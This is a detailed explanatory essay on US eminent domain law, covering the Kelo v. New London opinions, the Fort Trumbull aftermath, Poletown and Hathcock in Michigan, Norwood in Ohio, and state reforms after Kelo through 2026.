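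The owners' reasons for leasing matter because a court may treat a refusal to sell as evidence of market power when it has another cause. *The Political Economy of Urban Land Reform in Hawaii* (La Croix, Mak and Rose, 1995) traces the rise of leasehold to legal constraints on land sales by large owners. If this is right, the state might have solved part of the problem by changing those constraints. The reform did turn tenants into owners. The paper reports that Honolulu had about 22,000 single-family leasehold homes in the mid-1960s and fewer than 5,000 lessees by 1991.

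It is much less clear that the reform made housing cheaper. The Hawaii Office of the Auditor's *The Resale of Leasehold Properties Converted to Fee Simple Ownership* covered 23,754 conversions up to September 1991, more than half of them on land the Bishop Estate sold. After conversion, resale prices closely followed those in Oahu neighbourhoods where people had traditionally owned their land, rising or staying flat with the wider market. The auditor found little sign of a rush to speculate, since only 18.5% of the converted homes had been resold.

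This comparison could not show whether the reform changed prices across the whole island, because prices in the comparison neighbourhoods would have changed too. Still, it offers no evidence that the act lowered prices. Honolulu's median price for a single-family home reached $700,000 in 2015. In *New Perspectives on Honolulu's High Housing Prices*, La Croix attributes the city's high prices to its attractions, scarce land and strict regulation, and perhaps to homeowners who vote against new building. He does not list concentrated ownership as a cause.

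### Did these takings remove a harm?

O'Connor later argued in her *Kelo* dissent that the takings allowed in *Berman* and *Midkiff* removed a harm, unlike takings that merely upgrade a use. The distinction is appealing because it would protect an owner who is doing nothing wrong, but it does not fit the older cases well.

Under the Mill Acts, the dam caused the flood, and the farmer's meadow harmed nobody. If the farmer's veto counted as a harm because it kept the river from powering a mill, then any refusal to sell to a more productive user would also count as a harm, and the distinction would exclude nothing. The ditch in *Clark* and the bucket line in *Strickley* raise the same problem.

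The store in *Berman* is a closer case. The planners thought they had to redesign the whole area to stop the slum from returning. If they were right, taking a harmless store could help to remove a harm, just as firefighters may pull down a sound house to stop a fire from spreading. But firefighters should have some reason to think the house is in the fire's path. The executors could not get a court to ask whether the planners had a similar reason for taking their store, so the harm justified the whole project without anyone having to connect that harm to the store.

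*Midkiff* stretches the idea further, because the harm lay in who owned the land and what this supposedly did to prices. The same families lived in the same houses before and after the transfer, so the state was neither correcting a harmful use nor introducing a more productive one. The Court did not require Hawaii to prove that the harm existed or that the act would reduce it. If a legislature's rational belief is enough, a city that is losing jobs can also describe low tax revenue as a harm, and a street of modest, well-kept houses as part of the cause.

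## Kelo v. New London: economic development as a public purpose

The city of New London, Connecticut, wanted Susette Kelo's land for a development that it expected to bring jobs and tax revenue. It did not claim that her house was part of a slum or harmed anybody. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that taking land for this development was a public use. The Court therefore allowed an economic-development taking, in which a government takes harmless property and transfers it to private users in the hope of growth.

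### The plan for Fort Trumbull

A state agency designated New London a "distressed municipality" in 1990, after decades of decline. Six years later the federal government closed a naval research centre that had employed more than 1,500 people in the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood. According to the Supreme Court, the city's unemployment rate in 1998 was nearly double the state's, and its population of just under 24,000 was the lowest since 1920.

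In the same year, the drug company Pfizer announced that it would build a $300 million research facility next to Fort Trumbull. The New London Development Corporation, a private non-profit that helped the city with planning, designed a project to take advantage of Pfizer's arrival. The plan covered 90 acres of an area with about 115 private properties. It included a waterfront hotel, shops, marinas, about 80 new homes, offices and a public riverside walk. The city expected more than 1,000 jobs, higher tax revenue and a livelier downtown. In January 2000 the city council approved the plan and let the corporation condemn property in the city's name.

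Most owners sold, but nine owners with 15 properties refused. Kelo had moved there in 1997 and prized her view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. Owners or their relatives occupied ten of the properties, and the other five were investments. Nobody claimed that any of the 15 was blighted. Justice O'Connor wrote in dissent that these owners were not holdouts, since they did not want more money and did not oppose new development in the area.

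Four of the properties were on land that the plan reserved for research offices. The other 11 were on parcel 4A, which was to support the nearby state park or a marina, perhaps by providing parking. A Connecticut trial judge allowed the takings for the offices but blocked those on parcel 4A. The state's supreme court then allowed them all. Its three dissenting judges agreed that the plan had a public purpose, but they wanted "clear and convincing evidence" that the economic benefits would materialise.

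### Stevens's argument for the city

The Constitution forbids taking property from A merely to benefit B, but it allows a taking for a railway that must carry the public. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, placed New London's plan between these two cases. The Connecticut judges had found no evidence of an improper purpose, and the city did not know which developers and tenants would use the land when it adopted the plan. But unlike the railway, the tenants would have no duty to let the public in.

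The case therefore depended on the broad test of public purpose. Stevens found no principled way to distinguish economic development from purposes that the Court had already accepted, including mining, irrigation, slum clearance in *Berman* and land reform in *Midkiff*. He also cited *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) to show that a purpose can be public even when a private party gains most from it. In that case, the Court had upheld a law that let federal regulators use one pesticide company's data, including trade secrets, to assess a later applicant's product if that applicant paid for the data. The later applicant benefited most directly, but Congress could reasonably believe that sparing companies duplicate research would increase competition.

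This is Stevens's strongest argument. If Utah can make a landowner accept a bucket line because mining matters to the state, it is hard to explain why Connecticut cannot value office jobs as highly. His opinion is weaker on whether the city needed these particular houses. The city could argue that research offices should be near Pfizer, but it had only a vague idea of what to do with parcel 4A, where most of the disputed properties were. Stevens did not examine this. He followed *Berman* in judging the plan as a whole and left its boundaries to the city. He also gave weight to the city's long deliberation and to a Connecticut statute that expressly allowed condemnation for economic development.

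The owners warned that a city could now take A's property and give it to B simply because B would use it more productively and pay more tax. Stevens replied that the case did not involve a one-to-one transfer outside an integrated plan. Such a transfer would "raise a suspicion that a private purpose was afoot", and courts could deal with it when it arose. He cited a 2001 case in which a federal court in California had viewed sceptically an attempt to replace a 99 Cents Only store with a Costco. But he did not say that a one-to-one transfer would always be unconstitutional. *Kelo* therefore leaves open whether a more productive use can by itself justify a taking.

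As a fallback, the owners asked the Court to require "reasonable certainty" that the public would get the promised benefits. Stevens refused, writing that federal courts should not debate whether a taking is wise if the legislature's purpose is legitimate and its means are not irrational. He added that requiring proof of success would delay many projects, because construction cannot start until everyone's legal rights are clear. A city must therefore have a rational belief that the new use will benefit the public, but it does not have to prove that the benefits will occur.

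### Kennedy's test for pretext

Justice Anthony Kennedy joined Stevens's opinion, which gave it a majority, but he also wrote separately about pretext. He thought a court should strike down a taking if the evidence clearly shows that the government intended to favour a particular private party, "with only incidental or pretextual public benefits". If an owner makes a plausible accusation of favouritism, the court should take it seriously and review the record, while still presuming that the government acted reasonably.

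Kennedy approved of how the trial judge had examined the purpose of the New London takings. The judge heard testimony from officials and company officers and read their correspondence. The evidence showed that the city's economic troubles were real and that the state had committed substantial funds before most of the private beneficiaries were known. The development corporation had also considered several plans and picked its developer from a group of applicants. Pfizer was an obvious beneficiary from the start, but the judge found that the city mainly wanted to take advantage of Pfizer's presence, not to help the company.

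The corporation was negotiating to lease the developer some of the land for 99 years at $1 a year, and these terms might have deserved more attention. At that rent, the public's share of the gain would have to come almost entirely from jobs, taxes and amenities. A poor city may have to offer cheap land to attract any developer, so the terms do not prove favouritism, but the public would have lost almost all of its expected gain if the forecasts were wrong.

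O'Connor made two objections to Kennedy's test. Her first, a practical one, was that the developer's profit and the public's benefit in an economic-development taking come from the same project, so a judge can hardly separate them, and only a careless official would leave evidence of a bad motive. Her second was that motive should not matter. Suppose a city takes a bakery for a hotel that will employ 50 people. The taking would probably survive if the city invited bids because it wanted jobs, but probably not if the mayor had promised the site to a friend and had staff estimate the jobs afterwards. In both cases, the baker loses the shop and the city gains 50 jobs.

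Motive can help a court decide how far to trust the forecast. A mayor who has promised the site has a reason to want a high forecast, and perhaps nobody checked whether another site would do. Since courts will not test the forecast themselves, they need some assurance that the people who made it were trying to get it right. This is a good reason to have a pretext test, though hidden motives remain hard to find.

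Kennedy left open the possibility of a stricter rule, under which courts would presume some kinds of transfer invalid because the risk of hidden favouritism was so high. He did not say which kinds, beyond mentioning suspicious transfers, procedures prone to abuse, and trivial or implausible benefits.

### O'Connor and the Ritz-Carlton

O'Connor would have banned economic-development takings. She accepted takings for public ownership, such as a road, and takings for private companies that serve the public, such as a railway. She also accepted some transfers for private use, but only where the existing use of the property harmed society, as she thought it had in *Berman* and *Midkiff*. Replacing one ordinary private use with another did not qualify. She reasoned that nearly any lawful use of land has some side benefit for the public, so if side benefits were enough, the words "for public use"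 would not exclude any takings.

She then considered whether the majority's reasoning at least limited cities to takings that upgrade a property. She thought this limit would protect almost nobody, because hardly any owner can claim to have already found "the most productive or attractive possible use". She warned that a state could replace a Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton, a house with a mall, or a farm with a factory.

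The better-use argument gives owners little protection, because an owner would be safe only if nobody could propose a better use. The new owner would face the same risk. The Ritz-Carlton, for example, would have to give way to an office tower that paid more tax.

O'Connor was also right that the majority's rule did not require the facts on which Stevens and Kennedy relied. New London was poor and had deliberated carefully over an elaborate plan, but nothing in the majority's reasoning clearly prevents a rich city from taking a house after a short meeting because it wants more tax revenue. Stevens replied that any power can be abused. He quoted Justice Iredell's 1798 observation that a legislature could also impose absurd taxes, yet nobody concludes that it should have no power to tax. The comparison has some force, but a tax usually affects many voters at once, while a condemnation may affect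 only nine owners.

O'Connor's own rule has difficulties too. Stevens pointed out that the pesticide company's trade secrets, like the department store in *Berman*, harmed nobody. He also argued that the Fifth Amendment's phrase "taken for public use" concerns what will happen to the property, whereas her rule depends on what its owner was doing before. Her best-known example, the Ritz-Carlton, is awkward because a hotel serves paying guests, and the Nevada judges who discussed hotels in 1876 thought that the narrow test would allow a taking for one. O'Connor also listed a stadium as an acceptable use, so her rule would let a city demolish Kelo's house for a developer's stadium but not for offices.

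### Thomas on the original meaning and the poor

Justice Thomas joined O'Connor's dissent but also wanted to reconsider the broad test. In his view, the Takings Clause requires the narrow test.

Thomas began with the word "use", which dictionaries of the period mainly defined as the act of employing something. The public does not employ an office building that it has no right to enter. The Constitution uses the word in this narrower way elsewhere, for example when it sends certain state duties to "the Use of the Treasury", and it uses "general Welfare" for the broader idea. Thomas also thought that the broad test made the public-use requirement redundant for the federal government, which can take property only to carry out one of its listed powers and therefore needs a valid public purpose anyway.

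Thomas argued that the Court had adopted the broad test without much thought. In *Fallbrook*, every landowner in the irrigation district had a right to a share of the water, and the mining company in *Strickley* carried ore for others as well as for itself. Both takings could have passed the narrow test, so the Court had no need to reject it. Later judges cited these cases without examining the history.

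The historical evidence is less one-sided than Thomas's conclusion. He acknowledged that "use" also had a broader meaning at the time, that some early statutes let people condemn land for private roads closed to the public, and that state courts disagreed throughout the nineteenth century. He is more convincing on the Court's deference. He observed that judges do not defer to a legislature about whether police may reasonably search a house, yet they defer to a city that wants to demolish it. He also answered Stevens's complaint that the narrow test is hard to administer, arguing that a court can determine who has a legal right to enter a building more easily than it can decide whether a purpose is "purely private".

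Thomas ended by arguing that poor people are the most likely to lose their homes, because their communities are less likely to put their land to its "highest and best social use" and have the least political power. A hypothetical example shows why the better-use argument tends to favor taking their homes. If an office block would be worth $1 million after construction costs on either of two sites, replacing a $150,000 cottage would add $850,000 in value, while replacing a $900,000 villa would add only $100,000. A city that wants the largest gain will choose the cottage, and it will also pay far less compensation.

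Thomas cited the record of urban renewal to support his argument. Among families displaced by urban renewal between 1949 and 1963, 56% of the nonwhite families and 38% of the white ones were poor enough to qualify for public housing, but they could seldom get it. Defenders of *Kelo* can answer that New London was itself poor, and that a ban on such takings may leave a poor city with fewer ways to attract employers. Thomas's rule would also not protect a family whose house stood in the path of a highway or, as at Manhattan Beach, on land that a racist council wanted for a park.

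### What happened at Fort Trumbull

The city won the case but did not get its development. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it would leave its New London research site. Several parcels on the peninsula were vacant for almost 20 years, according to The Day's *New London approves Fort Trumbull apartment, garage projects*. In February 2022 a firm paid $750,000 for four acres, planning to build a hotel and 104 apartments. It was the first private company to own land in the district in two decades. By late 2023 it had not started work.

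In January 2023 the city sold three more parcels, totaling 6.28 acres, to another developer for $500,001, or about $80,000 an acre. Later that year the planning commission approved 500 market-rate apartments there, along with a 1,200-space garage, mainly for employees of the submarine builder Electric Boat. One of the buildings was planned for Walbach Street, where Dery had lived. The Day also reported that the long delay was partly due to a state flood-management certificate, which was unrelated to Pfizer. The certificate had limited new housing on the peninsula to 84 homes, then to 104 from 2011, and the state did not raise the limit to 604 until 2023.

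The city also built a $40 million community centre, which had opened by September 2025. RCDA's *Parcel 3B* (2025), a page from the city's development agency, lists an eight-lane swimming pool, a gymnasium and an indoor track. The centre pays no taxes, although higher tax revenue was one of the original reasons for the takings. It would have been much easier to defend in court, because a city can condemn land for a public recreation centre even under Thomas's narrow test.

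The city's forecast was therefore wrong, or at least about 20 years early. This counts heavily against the claim that the new users would put the land to better use, since several parcels had no use for most of that time. But it does not show that the Court misread the Constitution. Stevens asked whether the city could, in 2000, rationally expect benefits, and rational expectations can fail. O'Connor and Thomas would have had the same objections if the offices had filled up, because neither thought that successful economic development was a public use.

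The outcome is more relevant to Stevens's practical reason for refusing to require reasonable certainty, which was his fear that such a rule would delay construction. At Fort Trumbull, the corporation had no signed agreement with its developer when the trial judge heard the case, so requiring one before demolition might have saved the houses without delaying any building. A stricter standard of proof might not have helped as much, because Pfizer did build its facility and nobody in 2000 could have known that it would leave. A right for former owners to buy back unused land, like the one in Texas, does not require a judge to predict a project's outcome.

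One notorious failure is also little evidence of how often such projects fail. The urban renewal programme that Collins and Shester studied seems to have raised incomes and property values, though it harmed the people it displaced.

### Challenges since 2005

Owners still ask the Supreme Court to limit or overrule *Kelo*, and the Court has continued to decline to hear their cases. These refusals set no precedent and do not mean that the justices agree with the decisions below, but they leave *Kelo* in force and the limits of the pretext test uncertain.

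One such refusal came in March 2025, in *Bowers Development v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*. Bryan Bowers and his business partner had bought a site near a new hospital in Utica, New York, because they had heard that doctors wanted cheaper offices. The Institute for Justice, which represented the owners and had earlier represented Kelo, gives their account in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Infamous Kelo Eminent Domain Decision* (2025). It says cardiologists who rented out offices next door asked a county agency to condemn the site for their parking. The agency agreed and said the car park would improve job opportunities.

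If that account is right, *Bowers* comes close to the one-to-one transfer that Stevens left undecided, because the agency took a single property and knew from the beginning who would get it. In *The Supreme Court Has an Opportunity To Correct Its Kelo Eminent Domain Error*, an opinion piece from before the refusal, Tuccille summarises the owners' argument that lower courts disagree about what *Kelo* requires. The owners said New York's courts treat evidence of pretext as legally irrelevant, which would leave Kennedy's test with no effect there.

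A dispute in Baltimore raised the question of who can challenge a taking as pretextual. The city had taken 13.8 acres in Poppleton, a historically Black neighbourhood, for redevelopment. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Prevas (2026) wrote that six residents and a community association alleged that a city panel had ranked the developer last of five bidders in February 2005, citing his inexperience and lack of finance. While the bids were pending, he allegedly arranged a day of beauty treatments and a flattering magazine feature for the president of the city council. The city chose him that March. According to the residents, later changes to his contract gave him permanent rights over the land without requiring him to build first. The developer's lawyers at Pillsbury (2026) described the lawsuit as an attempt to turn frustration with a slow project into a constitutional claim.

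The courts never decided whether the allegations were true. In May 2026 a federal appeals court held that the residents had suffered a real injury if the empty land had lowered the value of their homes, but that they could not bring a takings claim because the city had not taken their own property. The residents asked the Supreme Court to reverse this ruling and revisit *Kelo*, but it refused in November 2026 (Bologna, 2026, *Supreme Court denies petition from Poppleton residents*). The appeals court's rule leaves a gap in Kennedy's test, because evidence of favouritism may come out only after the former owners' cases are over, and neighbours of the empty land cannot use it to challenge the taking.

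Owners did better in two other cases in 2026, but on different grounds. New Jersey's supreme court held in July that a town cannot condemn land merely to trade it to a developer for other land that the town wants for a public purpose. The court found no basis for such a condemnation in state law or precedent, according to *New Jersey Supreme Court limits eminent domain for private land swaps* (Knapp, 2026).

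Eight days later, a federal judge ruled against the town of Johnston, Rhode Island, which had tried to take 31 acres where a family planned 252 affordable homes. According to the family's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, the mayor had promised to use all the power of government to stop the housing. The town then said it needed the land for a municipal complex, a claim the lawyers called a fabrication. The town briefly gained title in 2025 after depositing $775,000 with a court, according to Rhode Island PBS's *State Court Dismisses Attempted Johnston Land Grab*.

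The judge held that the taking was void from the start because the town lacked authority from the state legislature, not because it failed the public-use requirement (Somin 2026, *Federal Court Rules Against Rhode Island Town's Use of Eminent Domain*). She therefore did not decide whether the town's stated purpose was a pretext, which would have been an unusual test of the doctrine. A municipal complex passes even Thomas's narrow test, so if the town had had the authority, the family might have had to prove that it did not really want the complex.

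## Stricter limits in the states: Michigan's reversal and the laws passed after Kelo

The US Constitution sets a minimum level of protection for owners, and states can provide more. Justice Stevens pointed this out in *Kelo*, which accepted economic development as a public purpose. Michigan had strengthened its protection eleven months earlier, when its supreme court overruled a 1981 decision that had let Detroit clear a neighbourhood for a General Motors factory. Most other states passed new laws after *Kelo*, but many of these laws still let a city take a sound house by declaring the area around it blighted.

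### Poletown

In the spring of 1980, General Motors told Detroit that it would close two old plants in the city in 1983. It offered to build a new one there if the city could find a rectangular site of 450 to 500 acres with access to a railway and a freeway. Detroit had no empty site of that size. The city considered nine places and chose 465 acres on its border with Hamtramck, according to the opinions in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. City of Detroit* (1981). The residents were mostly retired and largely Polish-American, and the neighbourhood became known as Poletown.

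The project would displace 3,438 people and destroy 1,176 buildings. Accounts of what stood there differ. Loyola University Chicago's *Unfulfilled Promises* lists 1,500 homes, 144 businesses, 16 churches, a school and a hospital, while the Boggs Center's *Poletown Lives* counts 140 businesses and only six churches. (The figure of 1,500 homes may still be right, since one building can contain several.)

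Detroit's unemployment rate was 18%, and almost 30% among Black residents, and the city stood to lose about 6,150 jobs when the old plants closed. It therefore accepted terms that greatly favoured General Motors. The city expected to spend about $200 million of public money on the site, then sell the site to the company for little more than $8 million, with tax reductions for 12 years. The company also wanted the city to have title to all the land by 1 May 1981. The court heard the residents' case on 3 March and ruled against them ten days later, by five votes to two.

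The majority thought the case depended on whether the taking would mainly benefit the public or General Motors. Michigan's legislature had declared that relieving unemployment was an essential public purpose, and the majority held that courts should rarely disagree with such declarations. But it said that when a taking benefits a particular company, courts should apply "heightened scrutiny" and require a public benefit that is "clear and significant", not speculative. It held that the factory met this standard and that the company's gain was incidental.

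Justice John Fitzgerald argued in dissent that the public's benefit was incidental to General Motors's, not the reverse. Clearing a slum helps the public even if nobody ever builds on the land, he reasoned, but removing Poletown's residents would not help the public until the company opened a factory and hired people. He added that taxpayers share the cost of a subsidy and can vote against it, while condemnation puts the burden of helping industry on a few owners. Since every business benefits society somehow, he warned, no property would be safe from a private buyer with a "higher" use for it. Justice O'Connor repeated this warning in *Kelo*.

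Justice James Ryan, the other dissenter, pointed out that General Motors had not guaranteed any level of employment, and wrote that "the plant could be fully automated in 10 years". He also argued that the company could build a car factory without eminent domain, and needed it only to build one inside Detroit to its own specifications.

Detroit had a reasonable answer to this last point. A built-up city can rarely offer a large industrial site without clearing one, so without condemnation the big new factories will go to the suburbs or to other states. Mayor Coleman Young testified that he hoped the project would show other old industrial cities how to assemble land. The factory's location also mattered to unemployed Detroiters without cars. But if General Motors would otherwise have built the same factory elsewhere, Detroit's gain was largely another town's loss, and destroying a neighbourhood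 is harder to justify if it moves jobs rather than creating them.

The Poletown factory opened in 1985 and ran for more than thirty years, so the project did not fail as Fort Trumbull did, but it fell short of the forecasts. According to City Journal, the factory employed about 4,500 people instead of the projected 6,500, and the suppliers the city hoped to attract never came. The Boggs Center says employment never reached even 3,000. Crawford (2018) puts the eventual public cost at about $300 million, including tax breaks, and notes that many of the jobs may have gone to people from the suburbs. The original plan implied a public cost of about $33,000 per job. Using Crawford's total and City Journal's employment figure, the cost was about $67,000 per job, not counting the residents' losses.

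The decision also bound Michigan's lower courts. When Detroit later took land for a Chrysler plant, the judges in *City of Detroit v. Vavro* (1989) called this use of eminent domain "unconscionable" but allowed it because *Poletown* required them to.

### Michigan's three tests

The case that overruled *Poletown* arose from an airport expansion in Wayne County. The county used a federal grant to help buy about 500 acres from neighbours who would suffer from the noise. The grant required the county to put that land to productive use, so it planned a 1,300-acre business and technology park called the Pinnacle Project. It bought another 500 acres by agreement, but by April 2001 the owners of 19 parcels were still refusing to sell, and the county tried to condemn the remaining land. A county expert predicted that the park would create 30,000 jobs, nearly five times as many as Detroit had expected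 to keep at Poletown.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *County of Wayne v. Hathcock* (2004) blocked the takings. Justice Robert Young, writing for the majority, asked what "public use" would have meant to someone versed in the law in 1963, when Michigan's voters ratified the state constitution. Relying on Ryan's dissent, he concluded that a government could transfer condemned land to a private party in only three situations:

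1. **Extreme public necessity.** The project benefits the public and could not exist unless the government assembled the land for it.
2. **Continuing accountability.** The public keeps some control over how the new owner uses the land.
3. **Independent public significance.** The government chooses the land because of some public fact about it, such as dangerous housing, and not because it suits the new owner.

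Any one of these is enough. They give different results for a railway, a slum, a car plant and a business park:

| Project | Extreme necessity | Continuing accountability | Independent public significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | Yes: it needs an unbroken strip of land | Yes: regulators can make it serve the public | Yes: terrain and the location of towns largely determine the route |
| Slum clearance | Arguable: one owner might block the whole plan | Not necessarily, once the city resells the land | Yes: the city chooses the land because the housing is unfit |
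| General Motors plant | No: companies build car plants without condemnation | No: the company alone decides how many people to employ | No: the company's specifications determined the site |
| Pinnacle business park | No: the country is full of office parks that needed no condemnation | No: nothing obliges the businesses to keep helping the local economy | No: any benefit comes only from what the new owners do later |

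None of the tests depends on the size of the expected benefit. This is the main difference from *Poletown*, where a large enough benefit could justify a taking. Young wrote that if the government could always take land for someone who would put it to better use, ownership would be "perpetually threatened" by the expansion plans of large retailers. Under *Hathcock*, therefore, a better use is not by itself a sufficient reason for a taking in Michigan.

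The test of continuing accountability is the least clear. Suppose General Motors had signed a contract to employ 6,000 people at Poletown for 20 years, with the land returning to the city if the company broke its promise. This would answer Ryan's complaint about guarantees, but a duty to employ people differs from a railway's duty to carry anyone who pays. *Hathcock* does not settle how much control the public must keep, so a city with a well-drafted contract might still persuade a court.

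*Overcoming Poletown* (Somin 2005) argues that all three tests are open to abuse, especially the third, because it protects blight condemnations. Cities have often used these to help influential developers at the expense of poor people and ethnic minorities. A Michigan city can't take a street of houses on the grounds that offices would be more productive, but it may still be able to take the street by declaring the houses blighted.

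### Norwood and the "deteriorating area"

Ohio's supreme court faced this problem two years later. Norwood, a small city surrounded by Cincinnati, had lost much of its industry and was millions of dollars in debt. A developer called Rookwood Partners wanted to replace a neighbourhood there with shops, offices and more than 200 apartments or condominiums, and the city expected nearly $2 million a year in revenue. According to ENR's *Ohio Supreme Court Limits Eminent Domain Actions*, the owners of five of the site's 71 homes refused to sell. Carl and Joy Gamble, who had lived there for over 35 years, were among those who fought the taking.

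The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Norwood v. Horney* (2006) describes how the city overcame their refusal. The city's code required a study of the area before it could condemn anything, so it hired consultants with the developer's money. They concluded that the neighbourhood was "deteriorating", although the trial judge found that all the buildings were in fair to good condition and that no owner was behind on taxes. The judge also found that the consultants had counted some negative factors twice. She rejected the city's claim that the area was a slum or blighted, but deferred to its judgment that the area might become blighted later.

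Norwood's definition of a deteriorating area shows why she had so little to work with. It listed signs including a lack of parking, high turnover of occupants and "diversity of ownership", which means that different people own the houses. Nearly every neighbourhood has diverse ownership, which is also why developers want help assembling land.

The state supreme court ruled for the owners. It held that an economic benefit alone is not a public use under Ohio's constitution, although a city may consider such a benefit alongside other reasons. It also held that "deteriorating area" was too vague a standard for taking property and unlawfully depended on speculation about a neighbourhood's future condition instead of its present one. Courts now had to examine eminent domain laws more strictly than the trial judge had thought she could.

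The court also struck down part of a law that barred judges from halting a taking during an appeal once the city had deposited the compensation. The city had already obtained title to the owners' properties and transferred it. Without this part of the ruling, a developer could demolish other owners' homes before they won their appeals.

*Hathcock* and *Norwood* both reject economic benefit as a sufficient reason for a taking, but *Norwood* does more to guard against false claims of blight. *Hathcock* allows the government to clear a blighted area but doesn't specify how bad the blight must be. *Norwood* also allows clearance, but it requires evidence of the area's current condition and a definition of blight clear enough for a court to apply. Neither ruling protects the owner of a sound house in an area that really is a slum, as the area in *Berman* was.

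### The public reaction to Kelo

*Kelo* changed federal law very little, but the public reaction was enormous. The House of Representatives quickly condemned the decision by 365 votes to 33, and critics ranged from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to the conservative broadcaster Rush Limbaugh. *The Limits of Backlash* (Somin, 2007) reports two national polls from late 2005. In one, 95% of respondents disagreed with the decision, but the question probably exaggerated the opposition because it did not mention any benefit to the public. The other asked about takings that officials believed would benefit the public, and 81% still disagreed, including 79% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans.

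Levine-Schnur and Wagner (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact* that Kelo prompted more new legislation than any other Supreme Court decision. They count reforms in all but five states. Other totals are lower, partly because some are older and some measure different things. Somin (2011), in *The Judicial Reaction to Kelo*, counted 43 states with reform laws. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Public Use Doctrine's Fate Will Be Settled in the Courts* (2026) counts 39 states with some form of legislation barring takings for economic development. These totals don't show how many owners are safer, because a reform can change almost nothing.

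In 2006, voters also approved ten ballot measures on eminent domain and rejected two, in California and Idaho. Both rejected measures would also have restricted other kinds of government regulation, so voters may have opposed them for reasons unrelated to *Kelo*. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Somin judged that six of the ten approved measures gave owners real new protection: those in Arizona, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, North Dakota and Oregon. He thought Michigan's might as well. *Hathcock* already protected Michigan owners, but a constitutional amendment is harder for later judges to undo than a court decision.

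### Bans, blight exceptions and laws with little effect

The most protective laws bar governments from taking property for private development and leave no easy way around the ban. The six ballot measures that Somin considered strong come closest to meeting this standard. Texas's 2009 constitutional ban covers only transfers whose "primary purpose" is economic development or higher tax revenue, so a city could still argue that its main purpose was something else.

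A strict rule can also stop projects that few people would call abuses. In the Bloomberg Government article, the Texas condemnation lawyer Charles McFarland describes an appeals court ruling that a city's lease of its golf course to a private operator may not be a public use. He asks whether a city should have to run the course itself to keep its power to condemn. If courts apply that reasoning to ports, which lease space to private shippers, they may block facilities that the public has long relied on.

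Many other states ban economic-development takings but make an exception for blight. The exception is reasonable if it covers only buildings that are falling down or endanger the neighbours, but Somin observes in Reason that some states define blight so broadly that almost any neighbourhood qualifies. A city in such a state can still take the same houses for the same shopping centre if it first commissions a study like Norwood's.

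Some laws have little effect for other reasons. Several were passed in states that had rarely taken property for economic development. Other legislatures exempted the places where owners faced the greatest risk. Reason's *The Limits of Anti-Kelo Legislation* cites Pennsylvania, which exempted Philadelphia and Pittsburgh for five years, and Minnesota, which did the same for the Twin Cities area. Of the 20 states with the most takings for economic development, 13 had passed either an ineffective law or none.

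Under the blight exception, a city usually makes the blight finding before it tries to take any property. In New Jersey, a town's planning board investigates an area and holds a hearing, and the council can then designate the area as in need of redevelopment, which can allow condemnation. An owner who ignores a notice about the planning study may miss the best chance to object. In Ocean Springs, Mississippi, according to the Institute for Justice, home and business owners did not learn that the city had labelled their properties "slum or blighted" until the deadline for challenging the label in state court had passed.

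A dispute in Carteret, New Jersey, shows how such a designation can help a town defend a taking. In December 2026, Ismael and Yolanda Centeno joined with the Institute for Justice to defend their home there. The Institute for Justice's *New Jersey Family Partners with National Law Firm to Protect Home* (2026) says that the borough wants to turn the house into a private parking lot. If a town openly took one family's house to give a business more parking, it would struggle to explain why this was not a simple transfer from A to B. A blight finding lets the town argue that removing the blight is the public use and that the parking lot merely comes afterwards. The family would then have to show that the finding was wrong.

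Owners have won that argument in New Jersey. In 2007 the state's supreme court held that a town cannot call land blighted merely because it is not fully productive, which prevents towns from using the blight exception to take land just because it could be put to better use. In March 2026, a court cancelled the blight designation of properties in Perth Amboy after an apartment owner and a business sued. The Institute for Justice, which announced the ruling, had argued that nothing was wrong with the properties and that the city simply wanted them. But these owners had to sue to get that result, and an owner without free lawyers may accept the city's offer instead.

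### Why so many laws were weak

Many legislatures responded to *Kelo* with laws that did little about it, which is puzzling if four out of five Americans opposed the decision. Somin's updated count in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Property, Popular Mobilization, and Protection for Constitutional Rights* classes 21 of the laws passed by 35 legislatures as largely symbolic. He blames voter ignorance. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to learn how their state defines blight. Legislators can therefore please voters with a law labeled eminent domain reform while keeping its exceptions broad enough to satisfy developers and mayors.

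Somin supports this with a national survey from August 2007, which he describes on The Volokh Conspiracy. Only 21% of respondents knew whether their state had passed a reform, and only 13% also knew whether it was likely to work. His theory also explains why the anger came so suddenly, although courts had allowed such takings for decades. Most people had not known about them. Citizens' groups proposed much stronger ballot measures than legislatures did, which also fits his theory, because activists who draft their own measure don't need to rely on a legislator to close the loopholes.

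The survey is stronger evidence that voters were ignorant than that their ignorance caused the weak laws. Developers and local officials lobbied against reform, and they might have weakened the laws even if voters had been better informed. Somin accepts that these groups led the opposition but thinks they would have had less success against voters who could recognise a weak law. Levine-Schnur and Wagner cite research that found stronger laws in states with more economic freedom, more valuable new housing and less racial and income inequality. Ignorance alone would explain those differences only if voters in those states were also better informed.

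Other opponents of *Kelo* thought Somin was too pessimistic. Bullock replied in a letter, *The Limits of Anti-Kelo Legislation*, that the new state laws should be compared with those in force the day before the decision, when nearly every state's rules were "completely rigged against property owners". By that standard, he saw dramatic improvement. Sandefur (2007), in *Has the Kelo Backlash Been Effective?*, thought the backlash had succeeded in ways other than legislation, because many more people now understood what eminent domain could do.

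Somin (2007), in *Is Post-Kelo Eminent Domain Reform Bad for the Poor?*, summarises another objection, raised by the law professor David Dana. Dana argues that the reforms tend to protect middle-class and wealthy owners from economic-development takings while still letting cities take poor people's land as blighted. This is a serious problem because the houses most likely to meet a strict definition of blight are cheap and in bad repair. A broad definition exposes middle-class owners too, but cheap houses would still be the most tempting to take.

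### Did legal limits change anything?

New York State passed no reform after *Kelo*, so New York City offers a test of how a city uses eminent domain without new state limits. Levine-Schnur collected records of the city's takings over 29 years and found that takings for economic development became 90% less likely after the decision, while the city's total use of eminent domain did not fall significantly. Levine-Schnur and Wagner conclude that public opposition can restrain a city even without a new law, and argue against overturning *Kelo*.

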